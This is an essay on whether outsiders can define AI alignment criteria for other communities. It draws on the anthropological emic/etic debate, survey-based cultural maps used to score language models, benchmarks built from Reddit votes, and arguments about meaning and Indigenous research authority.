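# Whether outsiders can define AI alignment for other communities

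## The question, and the difference between emic and etic accounts

An AI system is aligned when it behaves as the people it serves or affects have reason to want. The behaviour this requires can differ between groups, and someone has to specify it. Alignment criteria are the standards for judging whether a system's behaviour is acceptable or good for a given group. Developers rely on such standards, written or unwritten, whenever they choose which of two answers to reward in training or decide what counts as failing a test. A community is a set of people who share an identity, place, language or way of life and recognise one another as sharing it, though they may dispute the community's boundaries. The people who build widely used AI systems belong to very few of the communities those systems reach, so it matters whether outsiders can define alignment for a community.

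Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a painter who died last week, and it replies with a short, accurate obituary that includes the painter's name, a photograph and a few lines on the main works. A reader in London will probably find this helpful. In many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities in Australia, people avoid speaking the name or showing the image of someone who has recently died, sometimes for months or years, and Australian broadcasters put warnings before programmes for this reason. A reader in one of these communities may find the same reply improper, and painful if the painter was a relative.

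This case raises at least three questions. The first is whether outsiders can find out what the community's criterion is. A developer in California can learn from a book that naming the dead gives offence, but the book may not cover how long the avoidance lasts, whether a substitute name is acceptable, or whether the painter's family has already agreed to let people use the name. The second is who has the authority to decide what the chatbot does. Even if the developer learned all of this, she might not be the right person to make that decision. The third is whether the chatbot can apply the criterion. It seldom has any information about who is asking or what the family has agreed to, so it may be unable to apply even an accurate criterion that comes from the right people.

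People often confuse questions of knowledge with questions of authority. The complaint that outsiders "don't understand us" sounds like it is about knowledge, and when it is, better research would answer it. Often, though, it is about authority, and better research would not answer it. Permission doesn't guarantee understanding either, since a company may get a community's permission to write criteria on its behalf and still misunderstand what its members told it. Anthropologists have argued longest about knowledge, using the terms "emic" and "etic".

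### Pike and the two p's

An emic account describes people in the categories and distinctions that matter to them. An etic account describes them in an analyst's categories, which are meant to apply across groups. The American linguist Kenneth Pike introduced the terms in 1954 by cutting the "phon-" from "phonemic" and "phonetic". *Emic and etic* (Mostowlansky and Rota, 2020) recounts that Pike combined research at the University of Michigan with missionary work for the Summer Institute of Linguistics, a Christian organisation that translates the Bible into lesser-known languages. Part of that work was devising writing systems for unwritten languages, which requires deciding which of the many sounds people make need their own letters.

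Structural linguists of Pike's generation analyzed the sounds of a language in two stages. The anthropologist Salovesh (2000) describes the first, phonetics, in *Emic and etic?*. A trained phonetician writes down every difference she can hear and classifies each sound by how the speaker makes it: whether air flows in or out, whether the vocal cords vibrate, and where the lips or tongue block the passage. The training is meant to ensure that two phoneticians who hear the same speech, in any language, produce records that agree. In the second stage, phonemics, the linguist works out which of those differences matter to speakers of the particular language. *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction* (Harris, 1976) gives the test. If replacing one sound with another in the same position makes native speakers hear a different word, the two sounds belong to different phonemes, the units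 of sound that distinguish words in that language.

The letter p shows why the second stage is necessary. An English speaker who says "pot" with a hand in front of the mouth will feel a puff of breath after the p. There is almost none after the p in "spot". Salovesh used to demonstrate this to students with a lit match, which often went out when someone said "pot" but not when they said "spot". Linguists call the p with the puff aspirated. In English, the position of the sound determines whether a p is aspirated, and no two words differ only in the aspiration of a p. English therefore has one p phoneme, which speakers pronounce in two ways. Hindi has two p phonemes, according to *Phonological Feature Posteriors and Cue-Specific Accent Perception in Hindi- and Tamil-Accented English*. The Hindi word *pal*, with a plain p, means "moment", and *phal*, with an aspirated p, means "fruit".

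A linguist with only acoustic measurements could not tell that Hindi speakers need the difference between a plain and an aspirated p to tell words apart and that English speakers do not. Phoneticians measure aspiration by voice onset time, the delay between the opening of the lips and the start of vibration in the vocal cords. *An Acoustic Study of Voiceless Stops in Indian English* collects figures from earlier research. In Hindi, the delay is 12 milliseconds for the plain p and 63 for the aspirated one. In British English, it averages 11 and 44. Both languages clearly have both sounds. The gap is wider in Hindi, but the figures come from different studies with different speakers, and no number of milliseconds marks the point where a difference begins to change words.

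She could make some progress by looking at where the sounds occur. If the aspirated p occurs only where the plain one never does, as in English, they are probably variants of one phoneme. Some linguists of the period hoped to do nearly all their analysis this way, without relying on speakers' opinions. Harris replied that even the substitution test depends on a native speaker judging whether two utterances are the same or different. That seems right, because there is no other way to establish that *pal* and *phal* are two words and not two pronunciations of one.

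A listener who relies on her own ear can miss differences between sounds that matter to a language's speakers, or record differences that don't. An English speaker writing down Hindi may merge two sounds that Hindi speakers keep apart, while a Hindi speaker describing English may list two sounds where English speakers have one. Salovesh notes that the vowels of "beat" and "bit" distinguish two English words, but a Spanish speaker can swap them in Spanish without being misunderstood. Similarly, an outsider's rubric for AI (a written list of criteria for scoring answers) may leave out a distinction the community cares about, or penalise differences nobody there minds.

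The English p also shows that insiders cannot always state the rules they follow. Most English speakers have never noticed the puff of air and could not say when it occurs, though they always put it in the right place. Harris uses the word "paper", whose first p has the puff and whose second does not, to argue that asking speakers to analyse their own speech will not settle whether the two sounds are one phoneme or two. Speakers can, however, reliably judge examples. The same may be true of much of what people want from a chatbot. Someone may see at once that a reply to a grieving relative has the wrong tone but have no rule to offer, so a researcher who asks only for rules will miss that judgment. The analogy is limited, because Hindi speakers agree almost completely on whether *pal* and *phal* are the same word, and nobody should expect that much agreement about the right way to speak of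 the dead.

### From sounds to conduct

Pike thought the same method would work for everything people do. In 1954 he presented emic and etic as two "standpoints" for describing what people do, and he thought each had its uses. Two actions differ etically if instruments can detect a difference, and emically only if people "acting within the system" respond to them differently. Mostowlansky and Rota repeat one of his examples, in which two speakers make identical statements on the floor of a parliament, one to help pass a bill and the other to delay it. A recording would show the same act twice. The chatbot's obituary is a similar case, because the same text is a courtesy in one place and an offence in another.

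Pike compared the emic and etic standpoints to the two images in a stereoscope, which give depth only together, but he did not weight them equally. He called etic description "the starting point of analysis". An observer needs it on arrival and then corrects it. In principle, a wholly emic description eventually replaces it, though Pike doubted that this ever happened in practice.

### The dispute with Harris

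Marvin Harris, an anthropologist at Columbia University, took up Pike's terms in the 1960s and used them for a different purpose. His programme, cultural materialism, explained customs chiefly as responses to practical problems such as getting food. Harris treated etic analysis as an end in itself rather than a step toward an emic account. Its findings about what people do and why could contradict what those people believed, as in his study of the deaths of male calves in southern India. Other observers test such findings by trying to replicate them and checking their predictions, not by asking whether the people described agree.

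Harris's best illustration of the emic side is a mistake he made in a small Brazilian town, where he noticed children coming to school with only one shoe on. He thought it reasonable to infer that they liked going barefoot and preferred one shoe to two. When he asked, the children and their parents told him that two shoes would be better, but brothers and sisters were sharing a pair to save money. He concluded that the way to find out what people think is to talk to them, and that observers who guess will read in their own assumptions.

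Harris made a similar distinction about speech. In a videotape from a New York household, a mother tells her eight-year-old son twelve times in thirty-four minutes to leave the dog alone. Anyone who knows English can identify these as requests and count them, which is an etic finding. The tape doesn't show whether she expected him to obey or only wanted to register disapproval, and Harris held that only questioning could settle it. Similarly, chatbot logs show a developer what users typed and whether they came back, but much less about what they made of the answer.

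The case for etic accounts rests on examples where insiders' categories no longer match what they do. On Truk, a group of Pacific islands, the anthropologist John Fischer recorded that some married men lived with their fathers, and he classified the arrangement as patrilocal, meaning residence with the husband's father. Ward Goodenough classified the same households as residence with the mother's brother, even though the mother's brother lived elsewhere. He reasoned that because the Trukese traced descent through women, a man could not be living patrilocally by their own principles. Harris saw Fischer's approach as etic and Goodenough's as emic, and cited a later argument that Fischer's description was at least as good because residence on Truk was shifting. Goodenough's account would still be better for learning how the Trukese understood their households.

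Pike and Harris debated in person in 1988, before about six hundred anthropologists in Phoenix, Arizona, and did not reach agreement. Pike's most damaging argument was that scholars also grow up inside a culture, so their etic categories are only the emic categories of another community, the scientific one. Harris replied that if this were all they were, there could be no science of human social life, and that scientists' categories are special because scientists build them to make comparisons. Mostowlansky and Rota report that interest among anthropologists faded after the debate, partly because anthropologists were becoming less receptive to claims of objectivity.

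Pike and Harris disagree less about alignment criteria than their quarrel suggests. A criterion such as "Do not name the recently dead" is a claim about what certain people regard as proper, and Harris would also send the researcher to ask them. The dispute starts to matter when people approve of something whose effects they have not seen. For example, members of a community might rate a chatbot's medical advice as respectful, while clinic records show that those who followed it went to a doctor later than they should have. Their approval does not refute the records, which matter because alignment concerns what people have *reason* to want. The records do not settle, however, how much delay a respectful manner is worth. Pike's argument also applies here, because when an AI company sorts outputs into "harmful" and "harmless", its categories may be the vocabulary of one profession. By Harris's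 own standard, they would count as etic only if independent observers could apply them consistently and learn something general by doing so.

### Emic does not mean insider

The terms "emic" and "etic" describe the kind of knowledge someone claims to have, whatever its source, as the anthropologist Lett (2008) explains in *Emic/Etic Distinctions*. Many authors use them to mean "what insiders say" and "what outsiders say", but neither Pike nor Harris meant this. An observer can sometimes infer how people see things, which produces emic knowledge, and a member of the community may hold etic knowledge, which stands up to scientific testing. Pike's own field, linguistics, depended on outsiders being able to produce emic analyses, as they do when they work out the phonemes of a language. Salovesh, who knew both men, blamed Harris for bringing insiders and outsiders into the distinction, but Harris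 wrote explicitly in his 1976 article that informants can give either kind of description, depending on whose categories frame the conversation. If a researcher asks people to list those who matter in their lives, their answers are emic, but if she asks them to list everyone they dealt with, important or not, their answers are etic. In Chryssides's collection *The Insider/Outsider Debate*, Steven Sutcliffe defends the distinction for the study of religion because he considers it more precise than talk of insiders and outsiders.

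"Etic" does not mean "found everywhere", although some anthropologists defined emic concepts as peculiar to one culture and etic concepts as common to all. Harris objected that a distinction people draw in many cultures, such as that between generations in words for relatives, is still in those people's minds and therefore emic. Goodenough thought that anthropologists arrived at good etic concepts by comparing many emic descriptions. They never settled this disagreement, and Lett notes that no definition of either word has won general acceptance.

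The number of insiders on an AI project's team does not show which kind of account the team has produced. A community member who fills in a developer's form, under the developer's headings, is giving an etic account. An outsider who has listened well may write an emic one. On Lett's reading, an etic account has to survive logical and empirical testing, while an emic account is valid only if members of the culture agree that it matches their shared understanding. Outsiders may therefore be able to draft a community's criteria but not to confirm that they have got them right.

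Even a confirmed draft leaves authority open. A linguist can prove that Hindi has two p's, and an alphabet for Hindi that ignored the fact would be a poor one, but the proof gives her no right to choose the script. On who can define a community's alignment criteria, there are three main positions:

- Outsiders can, because careful research can discover what a community's members count as acceptable, and a general framework can also catch what they overlook.
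- Only the community can, because its members are the final judges of what their standards mean and have the right to decide which of them an AI system should follow.
- The two have to work together, with outside categories to start the inquiry and inside accounts to correct them, much as the psychologist John Berry proposed when he distinguished "imposed" from "derived" etics.

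## The case for frameworks designed from outside

The case for letting outsiders define alignment criteria is that developers need shared criteria to compare how well an AI serves different communities. It does not require outsiders to understand a community better than its members do. Suppose a developer has one chatbot with users in more than a hundred countries, and she wants to know whether it serves Jordanians worse than Finns. If each group writes its own test, and the chatbot passes 60% of the Jordanian test and 80% of the Finnish one, she can't tell whether it serves Jordanians worse or their test was harder. Some defenders of outside frameworks add that human rights already supply a few shared criteria.

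Marvin Harris defended comparison on similar grounds. The University of Alabama's *Cultural Materialism*, a guide to his school of anthropology, recounts his objection to relativists who thought comparing cultures was unproductive because each is a product of its own dynamics. Harris granted that no two events are identical when examined closely enough, but replied that "everything is different" is as true as "everything is the same", and that either claim, taken seriously, would end empirical testing. Researchers normally avoid this problem by keeping some similarities and ignoring some differences. A defender of outside frameworks can therefore admit that they simplify, and ask whether they leave out anything that matters for their purpose.

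Consultation is also expensive. People speak about 7,000 languages, and interviewing just twenty speakers of each would take 140,000 interviews. In the Google Research paper *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) observe that close studies of particular traditions are often impossible to scale. For most communities, the realistic alternative to an outsider's framework may be no explicit criteria, which leaves in place whatever defaults the chatbot's training produced. This is probably the strongest argument for outside frameworks, although it justifies them only until someone has the means to consult the communities themselves.

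Outsiders can also discover things that insiders do not report. *Emic, etic y ratio de sexos en el ganado vacuno*, a passage from the Spanish edition of Harris's anthropology textbook, describes his study of cattle in southern India. Farmers in the Trivandrum district of Kerala insisted that they would never kill their cattle or let them starve, in keeping with the Hindu prohibition on slaughter. But male calves there died almost twice as often as females, and among animals up to a year old there were 67 males for every 100 females. The farmers knew that more males died, and said that males were weaker and fell ill more often. Asked why, some suggested that the males ate less, and several eventually admitted that they let male calves spend only a few seconds at the mother's udder. Harris thought that farmers raised the females and let unwanted males starve because Kerala had little use for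 draught animals, an explanation none of the farmers gave.

Comparing regions makes Harris's explanation more convincing, and a farmer in Kerala could not have made that comparison from his own herd. If male calves were simply weaker, they should die more often all over India. But where ecological and economic conditions differed, female calves died more often, and some states had more than 200 adult oxen for every 100 cows.

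The study supports the fairly narrow claim that counting can reveal the outcome of a practice even when the people who carry it out describe it differently. The ratio does not show that the farmers were lying or what they intended, and Harris still needed their answers about the udder to learn how the males came to starve. Clinic records could similarly reveal that a chatbot's medical advice was delaying visits to the doctor, even if a community rated the advice as respectful. Asking patients would probably not reveal the delays, because each patient knows only her own case.

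### Hofstede, Schwartz and the Inglehart-Welzel map

AI researchers have mostly borrowed their outside frameworks from social science. Many of these are cultural taxonomies, fixed sets of dimensions or types that a researcher can use to classify any culture.

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, used more than 116,000 questionnaires from surveys of IBM staff in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The respondents had the same employer and similar jobs, so he attributed the remaining differences between countries largely to national culture. He averaged the answers by country and looked for questions whose averages rose and fell together across countries. In 1980 he published four dimensions: individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance and power distance, which is how far people accept that some have more power than others. He later added two more, including long-term orientation,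 which came from a questionnaire that the psychologist Michael Bond had built from values suggested by Chinese scholars.

Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist, began with the theory that people everywhere have bodily needs, have to coordinate with one another, and live in groups that have to survive. From this he derived ten types of value, including security, tradition, benevolence and self-direction. For a study published in 1992, teachers and students in twenty countries rated how much each of 56 values guided their lives. Schwartz plotted the values so that those with similar patterns of ratings lay close together. They formed roughly the circle his theory predicted, with tradition and security on the opposite side from self-direction. He used a separate set of seven dimensions to compare whole countries.

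The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew their cultural map from the World Values Survey, which covers about 120 countries and territories. They chose ten of its measures: happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and the qualities children should learn. Principal component analysis, a method for condensing many correlated answers into a few scores, reduces the ten measures to two scores, which form the map's axes. One axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance of diversity. The other runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and authority, to secular ones. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the map from 393,536 responses in *Cultural Bias and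 Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* and found that the two scores accounted for 39% of the variation in the answers.

### Placing a language model on the map

Tao and colleagues used the map to measure five of OpenAI's models, and later studies have followed their procedure closely. The researcher tells the model that it is an average human being responding to a survey, and asks one of the ten questions. The model may reply only with a number or one of the listed options. For happiness, it must choose a number from 1 (very happy) to 4 (not at all happy). The researcher repeats the question with small changes to the description of the respondent, such as "typical person" for "average human being", and averages the results.

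The ten questions use different scales, so she standardises each answer by subtracting the average human answer and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely human answers vary. Suppose the human average for happiness is 1.9 and the standard deviation is 0.75. A model that answers 1 gets (1 − 1.9) / 0.75 = −1.2, or 1.2 standard deviations toward the happy end. For each axis, she then multiplies the ten standardised answers by a set of weights from the analysis of human answers and adds them up. A fixed rescaling (1.81 times the first sum plus 0.38, and 1.61 times the second minus 0.01) gives the model's coordinates on the same map as the countries.

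In these studies, a model is aligned with a country to the extent that it lies close to the country's average. Suppose the country is at (1.2, −0.5) and the model at (0.4, 0.9). The model is 0.8 units too far toward survival values and 1.4 units too far toward secular ones, so the distance is

√(0.8² + 1.4²) = √(0.64 + 1.96) = √2.60 ≈ 1.61.

A model at (2.0, −1.9) would be just as far from the country but wrong in the opposite direction on both axes, so a developer needs the coordinates as well as the distance to correct a model.

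Tao and colleagues found all five models closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. On their common scale, GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. They then told each model to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4o, this reduced the distance to Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36 but increased the distance to Finland from 0.20 to 2.43. It brought the model closer to 71% of the countries and territories. A developer who had looked only at Jordan might have added the instruction for every country, and comparing countries on a common scale helps prevent that mistake.

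At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure with five open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Without a country in the prompt, these also clustered toward the self-expression side. Naming the country reduced the average distance for every model:

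| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | Tao and colleagues |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | Tao and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | Tao and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | Eren and colleagues |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | Eren and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | Eren and colleagues |
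| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | Eren and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | Eren and colleagues |

Since the distance is a number, software can try to minimise it. Eren and colleagues had a program repeatedly rewrite the instruction, keep the versions that brought a model closer to one set of countries, and test the best version on countries it had not used. The best version reduced Llama 4's average distance from 2.01 to 0.82, but for Llama 3.3, none of the automatic versions beat the simple handwritten instruction. Eren and colleagues caution that a shorter distance does not necessarily mean more appropriate behaviour in open-ended conversation. An instruction chosen this way might improve little beyond the model's answers to ten survey questions. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) describes trying to shift models along the two axes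 by altering their internal activations, but treats the axes only as rough anchors because they may hide cultural nuance.

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. The ten they could place on the map, including four Chinese models, all fell in the self-expression half. The other two refused to answer certain questions. One of these, AceGPT, which was trained further on Arabic text, would not answer the question about national pride. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 units, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved another model by no more than 0.11.

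Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model on each question. They added the variation between repeated runs to the variation between differently worded prompts, and divided the sum by the spread of answers across models. In 49 of 117 cases the ratio was above 1, so noise exceeded the differences between models. This undermines claims that one model is culturally closer to a country than another when the gap is small. It weakens the broad finding of a Western lean less, because the ratio compares models with each other and not with countries. The distance of 4.10 between GPT-4o and Jordan is also larger than any shift that tone produced.

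Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English, which may have affected the answers. *Faithful or evasive?*, a comparison of Chinese and American models as translators, cites earlier work in which one model's scores on Hofstede's dimensions shifted markedly with the language of the prompt. The country averages are also open to doubt, because psychologists disagree about whether such questions measure the same thing everywhere.

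Even a perfect national average is a poor guide to small groups. If a community makes up 4% of a country, roughly the share of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in Australia, and its members sit 3 units away from everyone else on the map, they would move the national average by only 0.12 units. A developer could match Australia's average almost exactly and learn nothing about how to write an obituary for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander readers. The survey method can cover communities other than countries only if someone has surveyed them separately.

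### Testing skills instead of values

Dev and colleagues designed their framework to test whether a model can recognise and handle cultural differences, whatever values it expresses in a survey. They borrow a procedure from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier for getting from a vague idea to a score. Researchers first define the idea explicitly (systematisation), then turn the definition into an instrument that produces scores (operationalisation).

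They define cultural intelligence as three abilities. Sensing is noticing that a request depends on culture. Scoping is working out which culture is relevant, using cues such as place names, dialect, earlier messages or the user's IP address, and acknowledging the ambiguity when these are not enough. Fluency is producing an answer that is accurate, reflects variety within the culture, and suits local manners. A chatbot asked about the painter who died last week would have to recognise that naming the dead may be sensitive, judge whether the user is likely to belong to a community that avoids it, and know that community's practice well enough to reply properly.

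Dev and colleagues propose indicators for each ability. For scoping, a tester might ask whether it is polite to finish all the food on your plate, and check that the model's reply reflects that this depends on the place. Some indicators compare answers with known facts, such as the ingredients of a regional dish. Others need human raters to judge whether a reply is appropriate, so the results depend on who the raters are. The paper reports no scores for any model.

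The tests would draw on a large store of cultural knowledge, sorted into what people make, what they do, and what they know or value. Dev and colleagues built the list of headings by combining topics from existing AI tests with categories from social science, using a language model to suggest additions, and revising the result among themselves. One heading is "Birth and death rites", so the framework has a place for the custom of avoiding dead people's names. The researchers would fill in the entries from databases such as Wikidata, from language models checked by human experts, and from communities themselves, so community members would supply content under headings that outsiders had chosen. One of the paper's sample answers uses Hofstede's term "power distance", labeling Dutch culture low and Japanese culture high, and advises Dutch users to disagree with a boss openly and Japanese users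 to be indirect.

The framework assumes that culture can be stored as items in a database, and that a chatbot can infer a user's culture from cues. Dev and colleagues accept that the database will never be complete. They also warn that members of a community disagree about its norms, so a test that rewards the dominant ones may reinforce an oppressive status quo. They propose writing the norms down so that developers can follow the desirable ones and override the harmful ones. This makes the choice visible, but developers still decide which norms are harmful.

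### Inferring norms from behaviour

In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) infer communities' norms from votes on Reddit, a site of discussion forums where users vote comments up or down. They treat 6,919 forums as communities and draw 12,149 test items from them, without asking members anything. For each forum, a language model summarises the fifty most upvoted posts as a statement of shared values, and also describes how people talk in the relevant thread. In the basic task, the model under test receives this profile, a post and about four comments, and must pick the comment the community preferred, as measured by votes.

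Reddit releases only a comment's net score, upvotes minus downvotes, so Lin and Wei estimate the two counts from the share of upvotes on the original post. Suppose 80% of the votes on a post are upvotes, and two comments below it have net scores of 6 and 3. At the same rate, the first would have 8 upvotes and 2 downvotes, and the second 4 and 1. Lin and Wei then add imaginary votes to each comment, in the post's proportions, to keep small numbers from producing extreme results. With ten imaginary votes each, eight of them upvotes, the comments have 16 and 12 upvotes, or 57% and 43% of the community's preference. The method cannot measure how divided people were about a particular comment. A comment with 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes has the same net score as one with 100 and 95, so the method treats them alike if they appear under the same post.

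Lin and Wei tested 17 models, and the best of them, DeepSeek-V3, picked the preferred comment 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing among four options. In another task, GPT-4o identified which forum a set of comments and votes came from 84% of the time, but it kept 92% of that accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the voting data, so it was probably recognising the topic more than the community's preferences. Models also did worse on forums with few subscribers. That weakens the argument from coverage, because the groups that nobody has the means to consult often leave the least text online, and many have no forum on Reddit.

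The method assumes that a forum is a community, that those who vote represent those who don't, and that people want from a chatbot what they upvote from one another. The last assumption seems the weakest. A joke may get the most votes under a question about a worrying symptom, but few of the people who upvoted it would want a chatbot to answer them that way. Harris didn't have to make any such assumption when he counted calves, because he used the count only to establish what happened to the animals and talked to the farmers to learn what they believed. Lin and Wei infer what people value from how they behave, and the same kind of inference misled Harris when he saw Brazilian children wearing one shoe.

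## The case for letting each community set its own criteria

People who want communities to set their own alignment criteria make two arguments, which often start from cases where an outsider's data doesn't show what people meant. For example, an upvote can mean that a comment was true, funny or kind. The voters know which they meant, but the vote count doesn't show it. The argument from meaning is that nobody can identify a practice, let alone judge it, without the concepts of the people who take part in it. The argument from authority is that an outsider who describes a community's standards correctly still has no right to decide which of them an AI system should follow.

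### The argument from meaning

The British philosopher Peter Winch made the argument from meaning in a 1964 essay about the Azande of central Africa. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard had described how the Azande blamed misfortunes on witchcraft and consulted oracles about it. To consult the most trusted oracle, a man fed poison to a chicken, asked the poison a question, and took his answer from whether the chicken died.

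Evans-Pritchard noticed an apparent contradiction in Azande beliefs about witchcraft. The Azande believed that men inherit witchcraft from their fathers, so one proven witch should make every man in his clan a witch, and one man proven innocent should clear them all. Enough verdicts of both kinds would imply that every man both was and was not a witch. The Azande could follow this reasoning, but they did not accept its conclusion and took little interest in the contradiction.

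*Different cultures, different rationalities?* (Lukes, 2000) sets out Winch's reply in detail. Winch argued that the Azande were not offering a theory of how the world works, so a European who pushes their ideas to a contradiction has misunderstood them. He suggested that Zande rites for the crops may express a recognition that people's lives depend on things they can't control, and may help them live with misfortune and the resentments it causes. The rites are therefore not necessarily a failed farming technique. Winch still thought that people must be able to check beliefs against something independent of those beliefs, and that every way of thinking requires some consistency, but he held that only the surrounding way of life shows what counts as consistent.

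Suppose a developer's rubric penalises any answer that endorses an unscientific belief. A chatbot that explains how to perform a blessing for a new house would then lose as many points as one that recommends a fake cancer cure. If Winch is right about such rites, the rubric judges the blessing by a goal that nobody performing it has. But Winch's reading doesn't fit everything the Azande did. They also asked oracles where to build their homes, and a man who builds elsewhere because of the answer is relying on it for information. In *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1973), which shares its title with Winch's article, Mounce doubts that a practice escapes outside criticism merely because it has its own standards of reason. Some critics suspected religious believers of appealing to such standards to avoid criticism.

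In *From the Native's Point of View*, the anthropologist Geertz (1974) made a more modest version of the argument. He recast the contrast between emic and etic as one between experience-near concepts, such as "love", and experience-distant ones, such as the psychoanalyst's "object cathexis". The two differ in degree, and Geertz thought anthropologists needed both.

In Java, Geertz knew a young man whose wife had suddenly died. The man greeted everyone with a set smile, apologised formally for her absence, and used mystical techniques to flatten his grief. He told Geertz that one had to "be smooth inside and out." The Javanese whom Geertz studied regarded inner feeling and outward behaviour as separate realms, each of which a person was supposed to bring into order. An outsider might take the smile for denial. If she wrote a rubric that rewarded chatbots for encouraging bereaved people to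 let their feelings out, chatbots would score well for giving advice that this man would have thought coarse.

Geertz's work, however, does not support the view that only insiders can understand a community. He discussed the private diary of Bronisław Malinowski, a founder of anthropological fieldwork. Published after Malinowski's death, it contained such rude remarks about the people he had lived with that his understanding of them could hardly have come from extraordinary empathy. Geertz held that anthropologists learn how people see themselves by studying the words, images, institutions and behaviour through which they present themselves to one another. He added that people seldom notice their own experience-near concepts, much as English speakers seldom notice the puff of air after a p.

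Psychiatrists face a practical version of this problem. In 1977 the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman introduced the term "category fallacy" for applying a diagnosis from one culture to people in another without establishing that it makes sense there. He took up an example from the anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere. Some men in South Asia attribute tiredness, weakness and anxiety to the loss of semen, a condition called dhat. An Indian psychiatrist could turn these symptoms into a questionnaire, translate it carefully, train interviewers until their results agree, and survey men in New York. She would find plenty of men with the symptoms and could report what percentage of them have dhat. Other researchers might get the same percentage, but the men would not recognise the illness. Kleinman worried that Western psychiatrists were doing the same thing when they looked for depression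 abroad.

The evidence on dhat suggests that a foreign category can fit some people and not others. When the psychiatrists Bhatia and Malik assessed 93 men who had come to a New Delhi clinic complaining of dhat, half scored above 7 on a standard scale for depression, and nearly a third received no psychiatric diagnosis. The belief behind the complaint has also appeared outside South Asia. The eighteenth-century Swiss physician Tissot taught that losing one ounce of semen weakened a man more than losing forty ounces of blood. The category fallacy is therefore a reason to check whether a category fits, and it may partly fit.

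### Does the argument make translation impossible?

Winch explained Zande magic to English readers, which he could not have done if people could understand a practice only by living it. He concluded only that Europeans had no category much like Zande magic and had to extend their understanding to make room for it, instead of sorting it into science or non-science.

Lukes tests the stronger claim, that different cultures have different standards of rationality, on a dispute about Captain Cook. Cook reached Hawaii in late 1778, during a festival for the return of the god Lono. His ships sailed clockwise around the island, the direction in which Hawaiians carried Lono's image. Hawaiians then led him through the festival's rituals. He left, came back with a broken mast, and died in a fight after trying to take the king hostage. The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that Hawaiians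 had seen Cook as a form of Lono, and that only European common sense makes this seem absurd. Obeyesekere, who was Sri Lankan, replied that the story of Cook's divinity was a European myth. He argued that Hawaiians could tell a British captain from a god, and that the supposed welcome for Lono was a ceremony that made Cook a chief.

Lukes prefers Sahlins's way of interpreting the Hawaiians but rejects his claim that different cultures have different rationalities. Lukes argues that people in every culture try to get the world right, and that nobody can understand that effort while denying that they share it. An outsider may therefore need Hawaiian concepts to describe what the Hawaiians believed, but can still ask whether those beliefs were true. Sahlins and Obeyesekere, neither of them Hawaiian, each accused the other of imposing European ideas on Hawaiians. Respect for local meanings did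 not settle which of their accounts was correct.

The philosopher Charles Taylor tried to explain how outsiders can take people's self-descriptions seriously without treating them as final. He rejected the view that an outsider may never correct these descriptions, which he called the "incorrigibility thesis". *Questions & Answers #4*, Rothfork's teaching notes on Taylor's essay, quotes Taylor's requirement that a good account should make "the agent's doings clearer than they were to him." The outsider has to master the terms people use to describe themselves, but she may use other terms to explain what they do.

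For those other terms, Taylor proposed a "language of perspicuous contrast," which presents both ways of life as alternative responses to something that all humans face. He considered a tribe that dances during a drought. An outsider may see the dance as a mistaken technique for making rain, or as a way for the tribe to express what matters to it. Taylor suggested that the dancers might not separate technique from expression at all. An outsider who grasps this also learns that the separation she took for granted is a feature of her own culture. Tchir's *Reconciliation and the Fusion of Horizons* applies Taylor's ideas to relations between Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal Canadians. It judges such a language by whether both sides are satisfied with how it states their differences. Some goods may still have no counterpart on the other side.

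A developer could try this with the obituary for the painter. The criterion "names the deceased correctly" comes from London. A broader criterion, "treats the dead with the respect their family expects", covers both London and the Aboriginal community, and makes the London habit of printing the name look like one custom among several. But the broader criterion may still be wrong. If people avoid the name so as not to disturb the dead person's spirit, "respect" leaves out part of their reason, and the community's members are the people likely to notice.

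### The argument from authority

A surgeon may be right that a patient needs an operation, and the patient may still refuse it. The surgeon has a duty to explain what she knows, but her knowledge doesn't give her the right to operate without the patient's consent. According to the argument from authority, the same reasoning applies to communities, which may refuse an outsider's definition of alignment even if it is right.

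*Decolonizing Methodologies*, first published in 1999 by Linda Tuhiwai Smith, a Māori scholar of education in New Zealand, made an influential case for letting each community set its own criteria. Smith (2007) describes how academic and popular writers have silenced, misrepresented and ridiculed Indigenous languages and knowledge, and asks researchers to examine the assumptions, motives and values behind their work. Reading and Walking's *92. Linda Tuhiwai Smith, Decolonizing Methodologies* quotes some of the questions that she says people still debate about research in Indigenous settings. These include who owns the research, whose interests it serves, who designed its questions and who will write it up, which a researcher may be unable to answer well even if every fact in the research is correct.

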